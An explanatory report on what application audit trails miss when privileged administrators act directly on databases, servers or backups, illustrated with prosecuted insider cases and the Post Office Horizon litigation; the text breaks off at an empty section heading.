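# Privileged database administrators and the limits of application-level audit trails

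## What does an application's audit trail record, and what can it not see?

An audit trail is a chronological record of what people and programs have done on a computer system. Organisations keep audit trails to hold staff to account and to investigate faults and fraud. Most business software writes its own record of the actions people take through it, called an application-level audit trail. For example, when a clerk changes an employee's salary in a payroll program, the program records the clerk's user name, the time, the field changed and often the old and new figures.

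The salary is stored in a database that separate software manages and separate staff look after. A database administrator (DBA) can usually read, change or delete anything in it without opening the payroll program. The people who run the database's server, or the storage beneath it, can reach the same data as files. All of them are privileged users, meaning people (or programs) whose rights include changing the system or its controls. The payroll program's audit trail does not record what they do by these routes, because the program takes no part in it.

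*Audit Trails* (1997), a NIST computer security bulletin, distinguishes system-level trails from application-level ones. A system-level trail covers log-on attempts, log-offs, the devices people used and the programs they started. An application-level trail shows in more detail which files a user opened, which records or fields they read, edited or deleted, and which reports they printed. For sensitive applications, NIST suggested also keeping "before" and "after" versions of each modified record. It warned that a system-level trail may be unable to follow events inside an application. An application also cannot record events that happen outside it.

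Some vendors document what their audit trails miss. Jitterbit's *Full Audit*, a manual page for a tool that companies use to build their own business applications, says the feature captures every insertion, update or deletion that goes through the tool's "business layer". The page also lists what the feature does not support: migrations (bulk moves of data), stored procedures (small programs that run inside the database), rules that write to the database directly, and "direct database manipulation".

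### Five layers, five logs

Suppose a company pays an employee 4,000 a month and a clerk, with proper approval, raises the salary to 5,000. The change passes down through five layers, each of which has its own administrators and can keep its own log.

The user is at the top, on a workstation that IT support staff administer. The workstation can log who logged on, which programs they started, and even every keystroke, though NIST cautioned that keystroke logging raises legal questions. An ordinary workstation log would show that the clerk opened the payroll program at 10.02 but would contain nothing about salaries.

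The application comes next, and an application support team or the vendor maintains it. It holds the fullest record of the clerk's action because only the application both interacts with the clerk and interprets the data.

DBAs run the database engine, the software that holds the tables and carries out commands on them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance by several national agencies on which logs to feed into a central security monitoring system, shows that an engine can record log-ons, the queries it executes, access to tables, changes to privileges, and access to the audit log itself. The agencies loosely rank fourteen log sources by priority for a typical organisation, and databases come tenth.

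Server administrators run the operating system, which treats the database as one more program and its tables as files. The operating system can log the administrators' sessions, their use of special rights and the fact that a file changed, but not that the change was to someone's salary. Under the same guidance, Linux servers should log all privileged functions, newly attached drives and any modification to the log files.

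Storage engineers or, increasingly, cloud and virtualisation engineers manage the bottom layer, which consists of storage and backups. Logs at this layer record activity by disk or file. They can show that someone took a snapshot (a copy of a whole disk at one moment), moved a virtual machine or ran a restore.

So logs at lower layers of the system record less detail, even though the administrators there can reach more. A server administrator who cannot log in to the database may still be able to alter its files. *Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving* points out that the engine's defences, including access control and audit logging, are part of the database software and so apply only to operations that go through it. Someone who modifies the files directly bypasses all of them.

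### Why the database log does not name the clerk

The engine's log usually records the approved raise under the payroll program's name rather than the clerk's. Opening a database connection takes time and memory, so applications commonly open a few at the start and share them among all their users, a practice called connection pooling. The application checks each user's permissions itself, then sends every request to the database under a single account, the service account. This arrangement also helps security, because a clerk with a personal database account could bypass the application.

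The drawback is that the database has no record of which person acted. Oracle's *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments* describes such people as "known to an application but unknown to the database", and offers two ways to pass their identity to the database. The application can attach an identifier to its requests, which the database then stores. This identifier is whatever value the application sends, so the database log identifies users only as reliably as the application does. Alternatively, the application can use proxy authentication, in which the server between the user and the database opens a separate session for each person within one connection. According to Oracle's *Proxy Authentication*, an administrator must first authorise that server to act on the user's behalf, and the database can then audit what the server does in the user's name.

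Organisations have to set up these features, and product manuals suggest that this step is easy to miss. PeopleSoft, a family of personnel and finance programs, can log changes with triggers, which are instructions that the database runs whenever a given field changes. Oracle's *Understanding Database Level Auditing* says that customers must switch on a particular setting for the trigger to capture the user's ID, and that this kind of auditing unavoidably slows the system. Eptura's *Working with Audit Logs (Oracle)*, a manual for property-management software, recommends triggers because they also catch changes made by other programs. But for users' names to appear in the log, they must log in to the database under their own names instead of using the shared account.

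Some administrators will know a service account's password or be able to find it. If one of them uses it, the log entry shows the same account name as every legitimate payroll change.

### Direct access

A DBA could also set the salary to 5,000 without an approved raise, by typing a command straight into the database. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes security rules for military computer systems, calls this direct access. STIG Viewer's *The DBMS must generate audit records for all direct access* (2026) reproduces DISA's rule from the February 2026 edition of its guide. Direct access is defined there as any query, command or call that reaches the database management system (DBMS) "from any source other than the application(s) that it supports", such as the command line or database management tools. The rule requires the database to generate an audit record for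 all such access, and an inspector who finds that it does not must record a medium-severity finding.

DISA defines direct access by where the command comes from, regardless of the account used. A DBA who logs in through a management tool with the payroll program's service account is still using direct access, although a log that held only account names would not show it. The rule also makes the database responsible for recording this access, since the application cannot. Related rules in the same guide, listed in ATO Pathways' *Database Security Requirements Guide*, require records of successful and failed log-ons. Another, in STIG Viewer's *The DBMS must protect its audit features from unauthorized access* (2024), requires restrictions on the tools that can view or modify audit data, both in the database and in the underlying operating system.

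SAP, the German maker of business software, has documented that an application's audit trail can miss changes made directly in the database. *Value change not captured in table CDHDR after update via SQL editor* covers the 2022 and 2023 releases of S/4HANA, SAP's main suite. When someone changes tables through the command editor in SAP's own administration tool, the application's change-history tables show no entry. A second SAP support page, *Identifying Direct Database Updates Beyond Application Auditing*, is for customers who have auditing on only at the application level and later need to find out what someone changed directly in the database. There may never have been a record of those changes.

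The database's own auditing, if it is on, can do much better. An old Oracle manual prints a sample audit record for almost exactly this case, an administrator changing a salary in January 2002. The record contains the full command with the new figure, the time, the special administrative privilege in use, the administrator's user name and the terminal. However, the administrator may be able to alter or delete such a log.

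### The restored backup

In a third method, someone with access to the backups changes the salary to 5,000 in a copy of the database and then restores that copy as the live one. No command changes the salary on the live system. The engine's log may show a restore or a restart, and the storage log may show who ran the job, but these entries look like ordinary recovery work. If the application keeps its audit trail in the same database, as SAP does with its change history, the restore replaces the trail along with the data, and entries made after the backup are lost.

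This is a clumsy way to raise one salary, because a restore undoes everybody's work since the backup and colleagues would probably notice. But even a perfect record of database commands would not show the change.

The table sets out the three cases on the generous assumption that every layer's logging is on.

| Layer and who runs it | Clerk uses the application | DBA uses a direct command | Engineer restores an altered backup |
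|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation (IT support) | Clerk's log-on; payroll program opened | DBA's log-on; database tool opened | Engineer's log-on; backup tool opened |
| Application (application support) | Clerk's name, time, old and new salary | Nothing | Nothing; recent entries may vanish |
| Database engine (DBAs) | Salary update by the service account | Salary update by the account the DBA used | A restore or restart; no salary update |
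| Operating system (server administrators) | Nothing about the salary | DBA's session, if it ran on the server | Engineer's session; replaced files |
| Storage and backups (storage or cloud engineers) | Nothing about the salary | Nothing about the salary | Restore job and the account that ran it |

In the last column, no log records the salary change. An investigator would have to find it by comparing the current salary with an older copy of the data or with the signed approval that should exist.

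### Completeness, integrity and attribution

An audit log can be judged on its completeness, integrity and attribution. Completeness means that every relevant action has an entry. Integrity means that nobody has altered or removed entries since the system wrote them. Attribution means that each entry names the person who acted, not just a shared account. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, which deals with computers that hold classified information, sets a demanding standard for completeness and attribution. Authorised staff must be able to audit any action that could give access to or release such information, and trace it to the individual or process that acted "or on whose behalf the actions were taken". The quoted words would require a payroll system's audit trail to identify the clerk behind an action, not just the service account.

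A log can be complete, show who acted, or be protected from tampering, and still lack the other two properties. For example, a payroll database might log every command, direct or not, but always under shared accounts, and a DBA might later edit the figure in one entry. The log is complete because every action still has an entry, but it doesn't show who acted, and one of its figures is false. Another office might keep an application's trail on write-once media, one of the protections that NIST recommended, but have all its clerks share a login. Nobody can tamper with that trail, but it has no entry for a DBA's direct change to the database, and any of the clerks could have performed the actions it does record.

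The least obvious combination is attribution without completeness or integrity, and *memorywire* (2026) comes close to supplying a real case. The paper describes software that stores the memories of AI agents. The software logs each governance action, such as approving or deleting a memory, with the reviewer's identity, and its code only adds entries. But the log is stored in an ordinary database file, and the paper reports that anyone who can write to that file can delete or change rows. (The planned fix includes a hash chain, which makes such edits detectable.) After a few deletions and edits, every remaining row might still name the right reviewer, even though the log was no longer complete or intact. The paper also describes a worse possibility, that an intruder fabricates an entry to frame an operator. Because of this risk, a name in a log without integrity is weak evidence against the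 person named.

A log can fail to identify who acted even when there is no intruder. In a sample system log in NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, someone logs in at the console as root, the all-powerful account on Unix machines, and reboots the computer a minute later. The entry reads "reboot by root", which could be any administrator who had the password. The next morning someone switches to root from a personal account before rebooting, and the log records the personal account's name.

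Official rules now ask for all three properties, but unevenly. Vought's memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), which binds US civilian agencies, requires logs that help determine "the identity used" for operations in applications and on systems. In the payroll case, that identity could be the service account. The memorandum grades completeness by the share of inventoried equipment whose required logs staff can search and retrieve, from 50% at the lowest passing level to 95% at the highest. Because this measure counts machines, a database server might pass without logging its administrators' commands if the agency's own plan did not call for them. Regular hashing, which helps to show whether a stored log has changed, is required only from the third of the four passing levels. Agencies have 320 days to reach that level from August 2026, when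 the US cybersecurity agency CISA released a companion guide. According to Help Net Security's summary, *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the guide warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident if key details are missing.

### Why administrators have this access

Somebody has to be able to reach the data without going through the application in order to keep the database running. Making a backup means copying everything in the database. Recovering from a crash means overwriting live data with an older copy, often while the application is down. Patches may require an administrator to stop the database engine, replace parts of it and sometimes restructure the tables.

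DBAs may also need to correct faulty data. Suppose a bug in the payroll program doubles the overtime on 3,000 payslips the day before payday. The program has a screen for correcting payslips one at a time, but a DBA can correct them all with one command, and most employers would welcome that.

Access can still be narrower than it often is. Oracle advises DBAs to use the most powerful type of connection rarely and to do routine maintenance through more limited roles that the organisation defines. But a DBA whose role allows them to repair 3,000 payslips can also use it to raise one salary. NIST observed in 1997 that an organisation cannot stop people from using resources they are authorised to use, and has to rely on examining afterwards what they did.

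## What have privileged insiders done, and how were they caught?

US prosecutors have described a few administrators' crimes in enough detail to show how much the logs helped catch them. William Sullivan, a database administrator, sold consumers' bank details for years. Joshua Schulte leaked the CIA's hacking tools. Nickolas Sharp stole his employer's data and demanded a ransom for it. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, conspired against the contractor that had just fired them, and about 96 US government databases were deleted within an hour.

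### Selling records he was allowed to read

Certegy Check Services, a Florida company, helped shops decide whether to accept a customer's cheque, so it held bank details for millions of people. Sullivan was a senior DBA there whose job included "defining and enforcing data access rights", according to FIS's *Form 8-K* (2007), a regulatory filing by Certegy's parent company. He was authorised to see the records he stole. He carried them out of the building instead of sending them over the network, and the company believed he did this to avoid detection. He sold them through his own business.

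A retailer exposed the theft when it noticed that some of its customers were getting sales calls and marketing mail after paying by cheque, and told Certegy. Certegy searched for a breach of its systems, then hired a forensic investigator to do the same. Neither found one, because nobody had broken in. The US Secret Service instead asked the marketing firms where they had bought their lists, identified the supplier, and established with Certegy's help that a Certegy employee owned it.

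Certegy was slow to learn how much data Sullivan had taken. On 3 July 2007 FIS put the theft at about 2.3 million records. Its second filing, the *Form 8-K* (2007) of 24 July, raised the figure to 8.5 million. With a usable record of what the DBA had copied, the first estimate would probably have been much closer. *Largo Man Sentenced for Stealing Consumer Information* (2008), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida, gave the final count as 8.4 million people, 5.3 million of them with bank or card details. Buyers paid over $580,000 for the data between 2002 and 2007. Sullivan pleaded guilty, and in July 2008 a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to pay $3.2 million in restitution.

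### Turning back the server

Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that builds hacking tools, and he was an administrator of the network where it built them. After he fell out with a colleague, managers moved him to another group in April 2016 and revoked his administrator rights over the unit's shared systems. But they overlooked his control of the server that ran those systems as virtual machines.

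At his trial, prosecutors showed that on 20 April 2016 he used this remaining access to return one system to a state saved a few days earlier, when he still had his rights. He copied backup files, put the system back as it had been, and deleted logs. This erased the application's own record of what he had done, as restoring the backup did in the payroll example.

Investigators reconstructed the evening from evidence in a lower layer of the system. Traces of the deleted logs survived on the server, and the storage system still recorded when someone had last opened a particular backup file. This was during the hour or so when the system was in its earlier state, and the file's contents matched what WikiLeaks later published.

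But nobody at the CIA was looking at any of this in 2016. The agency learned of the theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The NSA similarly learned how much Edward Snowden had copied after he had gone to the press. A CIA task force reported later in 2017 that staff had shared administrator passwords, and that the network lacked user activity monitoring and effective controls on removable media. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

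The case against Schulte was also hard to prove. In 2020 the first jury could not agree on the main charges and convicted him only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covers offences involving child sexual abuse images.

### Investigating his own intrusion

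Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment. He had administrator credentials for the company's accounts with Amazon Web Services, which hosted its systems, and with GitHub, which stored its source code. In December 2020 he used these credentials to download gigabytes of confidential data. He hid his home internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes traffic through another company's computers. He also changed the company's settings so that certain logs would be deleted after a day.

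Other employees discovered the intrusion later that month, and Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team that dealt with it. In January, while working on that team, he wrote to the company posing as an anonymous hacker and asked for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Ubiquiti refused to pay.

His home internet connection had failed briefly during the downloads. When it came back, his computer reconnected without the VPN, and the logs recorded his real IP address. FBI agents searched his home in March 2021 and asked about the VPN. He denied using it, although someone had bought the subscription through his PayPal account. A few days later he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that Ubiquiti was covering up a serious breach by an outsider. The share price fell by about 20%, reducing the company's market value by some $4 billion. He pleaded guilty in February 2023. In May a judge sentenced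 him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

Sharp was caught through logs that he had the rights to shorten. If his VPN connection had held, the logs would have shown a valid credential in use from a commercial VPN, and he would have been the person best placed to explain that to his colleagues.

### An hour at Opexus

Opexus sells US federal agencies software for handling public-records requests and internal investigations, and it hosts some of their data. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* identified it from earlier reporting by Bloomberg. Opexus hired Muneeb Akhter as an engineer in October 2023 and his brother Sohaib in March 2024. Both had served prison sentences for hacking, including intrusions at the State Department while Sohaib worked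 there as a contractor. In a letter asking Opexus how it had missed the convictions, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) noted that the company has maintained that both men went through background checks.

The brothers' first known misuse of the databases began on 1 February 2025, when Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) online portal, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib found the password by querying the EEOC's database, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, and someone then used it to get into the complainant's email. Because Sohaib queried the database directly, the portal's own audit trail would not have recorded the query.

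The company fired the brothers for another reason, their earlier convictions. The FDIC, an agency that insures bank deposits, found the convictions when it ran its own check on Sohaib before giving him access to its data, and it warned Opexus. The company dismissed both men in a video meeting on 18 February.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out the rest. At about 4.50 pm Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection, and he tried and failed to log in five minutes later. Muneeb's connection still worked. At 4.56 he locked other users out of an agency's database and deleted it. By 5.52 he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds. Between 6.22 and 6.28 he copied 1,805 EEOC files to a USB drive.

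He also tried to hide what he had done, without much skill. At 4.59, a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security production database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the database server's logs. Three quarters of an hour later he asked how to clear the operating system's logs. The indictment lists event logs among the things he deleted, and three days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' company laptops. Investigators could still time his actions to the minute. His questions to the AI tool became evidence, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* devotes a paragraph to them.

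Concealment made little difference, because agencies were soon asking Opexus why their systems were down. Sohaib had also emailed dozens of government employees that day to say the company had fired him. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a republished Bloomberg investigation, quotes his message, in which he complained that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. If that was true, the database's own log would have been poor evidence of who deleted what. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, nevertheless traced the deletions and the USB copying to Muneeb's user account.

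Mandiant reported seeing no evidence of malicious activity by the brothers beyond this incident. Yet a jury later convicted Sohaib of password trafficking over the query of 1 February, and prosecutors say that Muneeb also took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. Mandiant's investigators knew whom to suspect and were looking at the right weeks, but an engineer's query to a database he worked on may have looked like routine work.

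Some data was never recovered. Several agencies told people that requests filed in the four days from 14 February had been lost, as would be expected if Opexus had restored a backup from about that date.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegally possessing firearms. The U.S. Justice Department first said Sohaib would be sentenced on 9 September and faced a maximum of 21 years. By July, its case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, listed only one date, a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026.

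| Case | Access held | What they did | What the logs showed | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, Certegy (2002–2007) | Senior DBA who set other people's access rights | Copied and sold data on 8.4 million people | Two investigations found no breach | A retailer linked cheque payments to junk mail | 57 months; $3.2 million restitution |
| Schulte, CIA (2016) | Control of the server under the shared systems, after losing other rights | Copied hacking tools for WikiLeaks | Application trail wiped; traces on the server and in storage | WikiLeaks published the material 11 months later | 40 years, including for other offences |
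| Sharp, Ubiquiti (2020) | Administrator credentials for cloud and source-code accounts | Copied data, then demanded a ransom | Valid credentials, a VPN and, briefly, his home address | Colleagues discovered the intrusion; a dropped connection identified him | Six years; about $1.6 million restitution |
| Akhter brothers, Opexus (2025) | Engineers with administrative access; one account left open after dismissal | Deleted about 96 databases; copied files | Deletions and copying under Muneeb's account | Systems went down within the hour | One guilty plea, one jury conviction; sentencing hearing listed for 16 December 2026 |

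### Noticing the crime and naming the culprit

Logs were much more useful for identifying these people than for detecting that anything had happened. Junk mail raised the alarm at Certegy, a website did at the CIA, and an outage did at Opexus. Ubiquiti is less clear, because prosecutors said little about what Sharp's colleagues noticed. His colleagues may well have seen something odd in the cloud account records. If so, Ubiquiti would be the only one of the four cases in which a log raised the alarm, and it would have been an infrastructure log, not a business application's audit trail.

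Once an investigation began, logs were useful in every case except Certegy. The useful entries were usually in a layer the insider had forgotten or couldn't fully clean. Schulte wiped the record inside one system but left traces on the server beneath it. Sharp shortened the retention of some logs, but not enough of them. Muneeb Akhter asked for instructions as he went along. Sullivan went undetected the longest and seems to be the only one who left the logs alone. He had no need to alter them because nothing in them would have looked wrong.

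Luck and carelessness also played a large part in how insiders were caught. Sharp might have avoided detection with a better internet connection. If Sullivan's buyers had used the data less openly, the retailer would not have noticed anything.

In August 2026 Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, pleaded guilty to passing defence information to a foreign government (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). When the FBI arrested him in May 2025, the Justice Department said agents had acted on a tip that someone was offering secrets to a friendly country. They then watched him copy classified material by hand onto a notepad at his desk, a method that leaves no record of the copying on any computer.

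### What the larger studies counted

Four cases are too few to generalise from. The best-known attempt to collect more is a series of studies by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), covers 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to harm an organisation, its data or its staff. Keeney and colleagues drew the incidents from Secret Service files and public reports, then read the case records and interviewed people involved.

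Of these saboteurs, 86% had held technical jobs and 90% had received administrator or similar privileged access when hired. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Most were former employees, and many got in through accounts that nobody had closed, shared accounts or extra accounts they had created. Most of the organisations noticed only when a system behaved strangely or stopped working. The Opexus case two decades later was similar, including in how the company found out.

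The 90% figure depends on which crimes are sampled, so it does not measure how dangerous administrators are. In a companion study by the same two bodies, *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (2004), Randazzo and colleagues examined 23 incidents, mostly fraud and theft for money, and found that only 17% of the insiders had administrator-level access. Most of the others were ordinary staff who misused the applications they worked with every day. People without responsibility for security, including customers, detected 61% of the incidents. Investigators then used system logs to identify the insider in about three quarters of them. As in the four prosecutions, detecting the incident and identifying the insider were separate steps.

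In 2012 Cummings and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published a larger study of 80 fraud cases in financial services. Very few of the offenders held a technical post such as DBA. The frauds ran for an average of almost 32 months before the victims detected them, mostly through an audit, a customer's complaint or a colleague's suspicion.

More recent statistics cover many more incidents but are less specific to administrators. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 classified about 6% of its 12,195 confirmed breaches as "privilege misuse". That term covers any abuse of legitimate access, so a nurse who looks up a neighbour's medical record and a DBA who copies the whole table both count.

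### Why the known cases cannot give the rate of unknown ones

Few DBAs turn up in the fraud studies, perhaps because they seldom steal. They are well paid, employers may vet them more carefully, and they have careers to lose. Or they may steal as often as other staff but get caught less, because they can act outside the application and know which records an investigator would check. The short list of convicted DBAs is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

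The number of known cases equals the number of offences multiplied by the chance of detection, so case files alone cannot show how common an offence is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 administrators destroy data and 100 secretly copy it, and that employers catch 90% of the destroyers but only 5% of the copiers. A researcher who collects every known case will find 90 destroyers and 5 copiers, and may conclude that sabotage is the main danger. The researcher would find the same numbers if there were 1,000 copiers and employers caught 0.5% of them.

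Even a detected crime may not enter the files. The employer has to work out who was responsible and then report it, when a quiet dismissal might be cheaper and less embarrassing. Prosecutors have to believe they can prove it. Each step makes conspicuous, costly and clumsy crimes more likely to be recorded. Wrongful convictions can also add people who committed no crime, as happened many times in Britain's Post Office case.

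The same bias affects what the cases suggest about concealment. All the insiders described here were eventually caught, but an administrator who tampered with logs successfully would not be in the sample, so the cases can't show that tampering seldom works. They do show that a DBA can sell data for about five years without his employer noticing, and that an intelligence agency can lose its most sensitive tools and learn of the loss from the internet.

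Estimating how much insider abuse goes undetected would require looking for it without waiting for an alarm. An organisation could pick days at random, list every change made to its data on those days from a record the administrators do not control, and check whether each change was approved. It could also plant fictitious customers in its database and see whether anyone writes to them. The random check would miss people who only read or copy data, and the planted customers would reveal only people who use the data.

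## What happened when courts relied on a log that support staff could bypass?

Logs helped to show that Schulte, Sharp and Muneeb Akhter were guilty, but in Britain's Post Office case computer records helped to convict innocent people. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Most of the attention has gone to bugs in Horizon that could create such shortfalls. But support staff at Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, could also change a branch's records from outside the branch, and for years no log recorded what they did.

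More than 500 subpostmasters, who are self-employed and run branches under contract, sued in *Bates v Post Office*. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), had to decide how Horizon had worked and who could alter its data.

### The branch, the central database and the audit store

Branch staff sold stamps, took bill payments and paid out pensions through Horizon terminals. Every four or five weeks Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and the subpostmaster entered what was there. Subpostmasters had to make up any shortfall, though they could ask for time to pay if it was over £150. They could ring a helpline to complain, but Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. A branch could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster had completed the statement for the previous one.

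In the original version, Legacy Horizon, each branch's transactions went into a message store, with copies on Fujitsu's servers. Horizon Online replaced it in 2010 and sends each transaction straight to a central branch database that Fujitsu runs. According to Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the system handles about six million transactions a day.

A copy of every transaction also goes to an audit store, which is meant to be the master record. *Privileged Users*, a draft summary written in June 2017 for the Post Office's side of the litigation, describes the store's protections. Each counter transaction carries a number one higher than the last, so a missing entry leaves a gap, and a digital signature, so a later alteration should be detectable. Fujitsu then seals the files as they enter the store.

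The Post Office often did not consult this record. Its staff had to request extracts from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each one above an annual allowance, so they tended to use a management reporting system called Credence instead. In October 2012 Credence data indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the Post Office the money but denied reversing anything, and hired a forensic accountant. Fujitsu then checked the audit data and found that he had not reversed the payment. Fraser concluded that the Post Office should consult the audit data whenever it had a serious dispute with a subpostmaster, and certainly before prosecuting one.

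If a support engineer inserted a transaction into a branch's records, the audit store would preserve it just as it would a genuine sale. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for Horizon, testified that engineers could attach a comment to an insertion, which would appear in the audit trail but not in the branch. An investigator would therefore have depended on the engineer to add that comment. Without it, the audit record could be unaltered and still attribute the transaction to the wrong person.

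### How Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts

A team of about 30 specialists at Fujitsu, known as third-line support, handled faults that the ordinary help desks could not solve. *Alan Bates and others v Post Office Limited Coyne 2 Report*, a privileged document by the Post Office's solicitors, Womble Bond Dickinson, lists five methods of remote access and the Post Office's "headline position" on each. The table combines that list with what the evidence showed about visibility.

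| Method | What it did | What the branch could see | The Post Office's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted transaction (Legacy) | Added an entry to the branch's accounts | An entry that could look like the branch's own | Possible, but only one example found |
| Rebuilt counter data (Legacy) | Restored a terminal's records from a copy | Probably nothing, if the copy was exact | Possible, but only to replicate the copy |
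| Balancing transaction (Online) | Added a correcting entry | An entry with a distinctive identifier | Happened once |
| Privileged access (both) | Could add, change or delete data | Altered entries that looked normal | Theoretically possible |
| Repair tool (both) | Changed data on its way to the Post Office's finance systems | Nothing | Did not affect branch accounts |

Inserted transactions caused the most trouble at trial. Fujitsu's witnesses first said that anyone could spot these transactions because they would carry a counter number above 32, which no real branch used. The witnesses corrected this early in 2019, weeks before the trial. An engineer could use a real counter's number, and if the subpostmaster was logged on there, the transaction would appear under the subpostmaster's user ID. Fraser called this "extremely important evidence" for the whole litigation.

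One insertion shows how this could go wrong without malice. In November 2007 Horizon recorded a branch selling $1,000, then worth £484, but recorded no payment for it. Fujitsu inserted an equal and opposite transaction, with the Post Office's approval. According to a support record, the branch didn't know and "it's best that the branch is not advised". Two days later Fujitsu noticed that the branch was showing a $1,000 loss, which its engineer recorded as a genuine loss at the branch. Fraser found that conclusion insupportable, because Fujitsu had also corrected the finance system's copy by about twice the amount, and the new loss roughly matched the difference. The Post Office's barrister offered another explanation in court, but Fraser found that the documents contradicted it.

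The balancing transaction was easier to defend. In March 2010 a terminal crashed while a subpostmaster was moving £4,000 between two stock units, and Horizon recorded the transfer twice at the receiving end. Fujitsu used a special tool to correct the error, with the subpostmaster's consent. The Post Office's solicitors said that staff had used this tool 2,297 times but had affected branch accounts only this once, because the other uses mostly unlocked stock units. However, the tool was designed only to add records, and unlocking meant changing existing ones, so staff had used it well beyond its design. Fraser still considered the argument about the tool a side issue, because staff with more powerful access did not need it.

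### The APPSUP role and its logs

The most important of these powers was a role on the branch database called APPSUP. Both sides' experts agreed that anyone who held it could do almost anything on Horizon. In a fault record that Fujitsu opened in February 2011, one of the company's software architects wrote that support staff should normally have read-only access and should receive APPSUP temporarily, with authorisation, to make emergency changes. In practice the whole third-line team had held it all along. One of its members, Anne Chambers, wrote in the same record, "When we go off piste we use appsup", and asked whether the team could keep both roles. According to another entry, the customer (the Post Office) was unaware of the problem.

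Other Fujitsu staff had similar powers. Some held the database software's own administrator role, and Godeseth agreed that they could update or delete branch data without the correction tool. A group in Ireland supported the hardware and had powerful rights at the operating-system level.

Fujitsu kept no logs of these privileged users before 2009. From 2009 until July 2015, the logs recorded only when a user logged on and off. From July 2015 they also recorded actions, but the experts agreed that even these entries contained too little information to be useful evidence about remote access. Fujitsu kept separate records of approved changes. Fraser found that these were piecemeal, that staff had written a fair number of them after the event, and that in many cases the person who requested a change also monitored it.

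Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019 in the logs that existed. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, agreed that this matched his own review and said it amounted to about one person using the role each working day. Nobody could tell the court what most of those sessions had involved. Stephen Parker, who ran the support team, expected that nearly all were routine and could not recall any that changed transaction data, but he had not examined the logs. Godeseth said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used the role to change transaction data. Fraser gave that no weight because Godeseth had no way of finding out.

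### From denial to "rare and controlled"

For years the Post Office maintained that nobody could alter a branch's records from outside the branch without the subpostmaster knowing, but people on its own side were less sure. In November 2014 an email, *Remote access* (2014), circulated a note on the question, revised after a call with Fujitsu and new information from Deloitte, the accountancy firm. The sender asked a colleague to check the note for technical errors. By then Horizon had been in use for more than a decade.

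Richard Roll, who worked in third-line support from 2001 to 2004, did much to end the denials by testifying that the team could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In his first witness statement, Parker called this inaccurate and misleading, but he later corrected the statement. By the time Fujitsu's witnesses came to court, they accepted that Roll had been right. Fraser found that the Post Office had made misleading public statements, partly because Fujitsu had kept the extent of its powers secret.

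The Post Office then argued that such access was rare, controlled and very unlikely to explain a shortfall. *Privileged Users* contains the fullest version of this argument. On this account, staff had other tools for correcting errors and little reason to use privileged access. Every log-on in a sample matched an authorised work order, and none of those orders required a change to branch transactions. A malicious insider would have needed weeks or months to get past the signatures and seals, and had no obvious motive.

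Parts of this argument are persuasive. Nobody has shown that a Fujitsu engineer stole from a branch by this method, and most privileged sessions probably were maintenance. But the argument about motive covers only deliberate fraud, and the engineers in 2007 were trying to fix an error. The sample could show what the work orders asked for, but not what staff typed. The draft also reasoned that branch staff would notice a privileged user's change in their transaction log, although it had said a few paragraphs earlier that such a change would look like one of the branch's own transactions.

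The draft's strongest technical point was that a lone insider could not disguise a change to the branch database. This depended on separation of duties, because the people who could change the database were not supposed to have access to the server that held the signing keys. But the draft also reported that some current privileged users had access to both, with a gap left for the number. Beside the gap, a reviewer, Mark Westbrook, wrote, "32 we think but would need to check." Nobody could say how long this had been going on, because Fujitsu had kept no list of past users. Westbrook also asked whether the draft's claim that few people in the world could carry out such a fraud was "overly strong".

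### What the auditors said, and what Fujitsu changed

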